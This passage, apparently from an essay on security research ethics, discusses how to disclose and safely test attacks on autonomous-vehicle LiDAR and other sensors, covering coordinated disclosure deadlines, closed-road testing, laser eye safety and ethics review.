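Publishing an attack can make it easier to carry out. Detailed instructions for building the roadside laser, for example, would spare later attackers much of the first developer's work. Researchers can publish the weakness, test conditions, success rates and effect of defences, while sharing the exact patterns, signal settings and equipment designs only with affected manufacturers and trusted reviewers. But this makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

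Manufacturers should hear about a weakness before the public does. Software researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A LiDAR weakness may affect several car makers and require new hardware to fix, so a longer deadline may be reasonable, with measures such as lower speeds in the meantime. An open-ended delay would leave vehicle users unaware of the risk. Manufacturers can help by naming a contact for security reports and promising not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules.

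Teams should run road tests on closed roads, with the owner's permission and no bystanders. Before the first run, they should agree on when to abort and give someone a brake that works independently of the software under test. Tests should start at low speed, with soft dummies in place of anything the car might hit, as in Sato and colleagues' test with Autoware.

Tests with lasers need an eye-safety assessment that covers reflections and anyone beyond the target. Many countries restrict radio interference, even on private land, so teams may need a licence or a shielded room. Tests on headset wearers need an ethics review, a clear floor and someone close enough to stop the participant. Deceiving a robotaxi in traffic is never an acceptable test, because its passengers and the people around it haven't agreed to take part.
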